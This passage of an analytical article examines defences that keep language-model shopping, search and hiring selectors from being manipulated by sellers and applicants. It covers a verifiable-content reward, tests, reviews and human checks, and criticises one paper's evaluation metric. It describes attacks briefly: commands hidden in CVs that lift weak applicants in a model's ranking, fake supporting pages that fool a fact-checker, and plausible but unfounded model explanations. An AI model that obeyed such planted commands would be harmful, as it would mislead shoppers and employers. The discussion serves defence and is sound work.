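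The calculation changes if some of the effort improves the blender. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) distinguish gaming from effort that can improve the outcome. A seller could spend money on a quieter motor or on a description that makes the motor sound quiet. If the selector can't tell the difference, the description is the cheaper way to get the blender chosen. A better rule would reward something that is easier to obtain with a quiet motor than without one.

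Xu and colleagues apply this idea to AI search. They start from their contest between a supplier and a platform, in which the best penalty for manipulation weakens as its signs overlap with those of quality. If α is the strength of the penalty for signs of manipulation, the platform's best choice is

α = max{0, (B − kρ) / C}.

B is how quickly a penalty reduces the manipulator's visibility, and k is how much the platform loses by also penalising good pages. C is how quickly a stronger penalty becomes less worthwhile, and ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation. If B = 0.5, k = 1 and C = 1, the best penalty is 0.5 when ρ is 0, 0.2 when ρ is 0.3, and zero once ρ reaches 0.5.

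The theorem applies to small penalties and assumes that only the correlation changes. In a real market, sellers would copy the style of good pages, which might also change B and k.

Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for verifiable content. The platform compares a page before and after an edit, and a language model counts the facts, figures and named sources that the original supports and the edit makes more prominent. If there are n of them, the page's suspicion score becomes

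suspicion − λ × min(cap, credit per fact × n),

where λ sets the strength of the reward. The initial suspicion depends on how well the page matches the supplier's known tactics and how much of it has changed. In their example, a rewritten page for earbuds earns credit for making the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight easier to find. It earns nothing for adding "industry-leading".

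The system then puts pages with lower scores earlier in the prompt and adds a warning about the supplier's tactics, but doesn't remove any pages. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the same assessment as text without reordering the pages, the advantage disappeared. The reward therefore seems to work through position bias, and it could fail or backfire with a model that favours later positions.

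They tested it on three sets of queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, running five rounds for each of the nine combinations. On the paper's main measure, the reward beat the best of three other defences by an average of 12.1 percentage points. The lead ranged from about 2 to 24 points, and the three tests on Claude accounted for more than half of the combined lead.

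This measure has a serious flaw. It uses the supplier's visibility with unedited pages (g₀), with edited pages and no defence (g₁), and with edited pages and the defence (g₂). The total adds the platform's result to the supplier's:

(g₁ − g₂)/g₁ + (g₂ − g₀)/g₀ = g₂ × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁).

If editing brings no benefit even without a defence, g₁ equals g₀ and the total is zero, however good the defence is. If editing helps, the total rises with the visibility the defence leaves the supplier. A platform would then score higher by switching the defence off than by using one that returns the page exactly to its original visibility.

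The published figures suggest that this affected the comparison. For the shopping test with Gemini, they imply that without a defence, edits written under the reward would have raised the supplier's visibility by 19%, while edits written under the other three defences would have changed it by about 1%. Much of the reward's lead therefore arises because suppliers facing it wrote pages that would have been more visible without a defence.

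The separate results are more informative. In the same test, the defence cut the 19% gain to 2%. Across all nine combinations, the supplier's final visibility ranged from 4.8% below its original level to 2.2% above it. So in this simulation, editing gave suppliers little advantage over leaving the page alone, even when it made facts easier to find. The reward seems to have changed the kind of edits suppliers made without giving them much reason to edit.

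The edits were somewhat better under the reward than under the other defences. A language model rated the quality of the rewritten pages from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.760 under the reward and 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences. The difference in answer quality was smaller, at 0.520 compared with at most 0.515. The reward also kept an advantage, though a smaller one, when the supplier knew the rule and tried to exploit it.

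### When the original is wrong or missing

The reward depends on comparing two versions of a page, and many candidates have only one. A new blender has no old listing, and an employer usually sees an applicant's CV for the first time. Xu and colleagues point to studies from the early 2000s that found about 40% of web pages changed within a week and about 8% were new. Still, the system can penalise a page without an earlier version but can't reward it.

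A more basic problem is that a claim in the original can be false. If the first version of a listing gives a false noise level, moving that number to the top still earns credit, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A seller who knows the rule could put every useful lie in the first version and make the lies prominent later. And if the platform always compares a page with the version just before it, a false claim added in one version counts as supported in the next.

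The rule can also fail to reward the most useful edit. A seller who adds the blender's missing wattage gets no credit, even though the information is new and true, because the original description doesn't support it. The system rewards sellers for presenting existing information better, but shoppers may care more about what was missing.

Xu and colleagues chose this narrow rule because broader ones were easier to exploit. They considered rewarding signs of authority, such as attributions to experts, but most of the content that would have earned credit was unverifiable. They also let the attacker create a separate web page that backed up its invented claims. When the checker relied on that page, it missed a substantial share of the unsupported claims. A platform that wants to check facts outside the listing therefore needs a source that the seller doesn't control.

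### Evidence the seller doesn't write

For a blender, that source could be a laboratory that measures noise. A seller can still call the blender quiet, but the selector uses the laboratory's number. The cheapest way to improve that number may then be to build a quieter blender, which is the kind of effort Kleinberg and Raghavan favour.

Tests also have weaknesses. A laboratory that sellers choose and pay has a reason to please them, and a seller can submit a better blender than the one customers receive. A manufacturer may also design for what the test measures, for example by making its blender quiet only at the tested speed. The shop can reduce these problems by buying blenders anonymously and varying the test, but it probably can't afford to do so for every product.

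For software tools, a platform can collect evidence while agents work. It can record how often a tool returns a valid result, how long it takes, and how often the agent has to try another tool afterwards. These records are more useful than the number of calls, which a boastful description can increase. Tool makers could still send their own tools easy requests to raise the success rate. New tools have no record, so the platform has to send them some calls to learn whether they are any good.

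Reviews can provide evidence from outside the seller, but sellers may secretly write some of them. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested responded strongly to small differences in star ratings. If a shop makes its selector ignore descriptions and rely on ratings, fake reviews become more valuable. Accepting reviews only from confirmed buyers raises the cost of faking them, but a seller can still pay people to buy the product and review it.

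Human checks are most useful where they can change a decision. An employer who plans to interview ten of 100 applicants could have a recruiter read the CVs that the model ranked from 6th to 15th. A small change in wording could easily have put any of these applicants on the other side of the cut-off, and reading ten CVs takes a tenth as long as reading all 100.

But this check misses the largest manipulations. In the tests by Baxi and colleagues, a command could lift a weaker applicant almost to the top of DeepSeek's ranking, well above the cut-off. The recruiter should therefore read the CVs of everyone who is about to get an interview, plus those of a few applicants just below. Reading the first 15 adds only five CVs. Checking some random CVs further down could show whether the model is rejecting good applicants, which a review of the top of the list can't reveal.

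Recruiters make mistakes too, and the experienced people who judged applicants for Mu and colleagues often disagreed. A model's explanation can be plausible but unfounded, as in Wirth's test, so it would be safer for a recruiter to read the CV before seeing the model's rank or reasons.

Random checks can also deter manipulation without covering every candidate. Suppose that an unsupported claim gains a blender company 35 points of recommendations in a week. If a check exposes the claim, the company gains nothing and the shop removes the blender for 20 weeks, which costs it its usual 10 points each week. The claim stops paying when the probability p of a successful check satisfies

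200p > 35(1 − p),

so p has to be above about 15%. A longer ban would allow fewer checks, but it would also do more damage to an honest company that the shop wrongly accused. The penalty has no force against a seller who can simply open a new account.

### What the defences cost

A defence that takes the operator few resources to run can still harm an honest candidate by causing them to lose a place.

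| Defence | Main cost | What still works for a manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | The developer has to train and retest each model | Claims without commands, and the occasional command |
| Paraphrasing | A model call for each new description, and lost detail | Biased or false factual claims |
| Fixed fields | Designing the form, and losing whatever doesn't fit | False entries |
| Reading pages as images | More time and computing power per document | Anything in visible text |
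| GEO Defender | Training a small reranker, and longer prompts if the operator adds the rules | Possibly text written to get past it, which nobody has tested |
| Reward for verifiable content | A model call for each changed page, and storage of old versions | Lies in the first version |
| Tests and human checks | Money and staff time for each candidate checked | Fake reviews, special test samples and deceived reviewers |

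The automated defences don't have to slow the system down much. Xu and colleagues measured about 400 milliseconds of processing per question both with and without the reward, because the platform compares the old and new pages before the user asks. A shop could likewise paraphrase a listing once and reuse the paraphrase until the seller changes the listing.

Combining defences can create new problems. If a shop paraphrases every listing before GEO Defender's reranker processes it, all the listings will be in a chatbot's style, which may remove the differences the reranker was trained to detect. Paraphrasing could also remove the exact figures that the verifiable-content reward compares. The shop would have to run those checks on the original listings and give the paraphrased versions only to the model that makes the final choice.

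Outside tests fit well with fixed fields, because a laboratory's measurement can replace the seller's own entry. The shop could pay for tests only where a false number would change which blender the assistant recommends, and let sellers fill in most fields.
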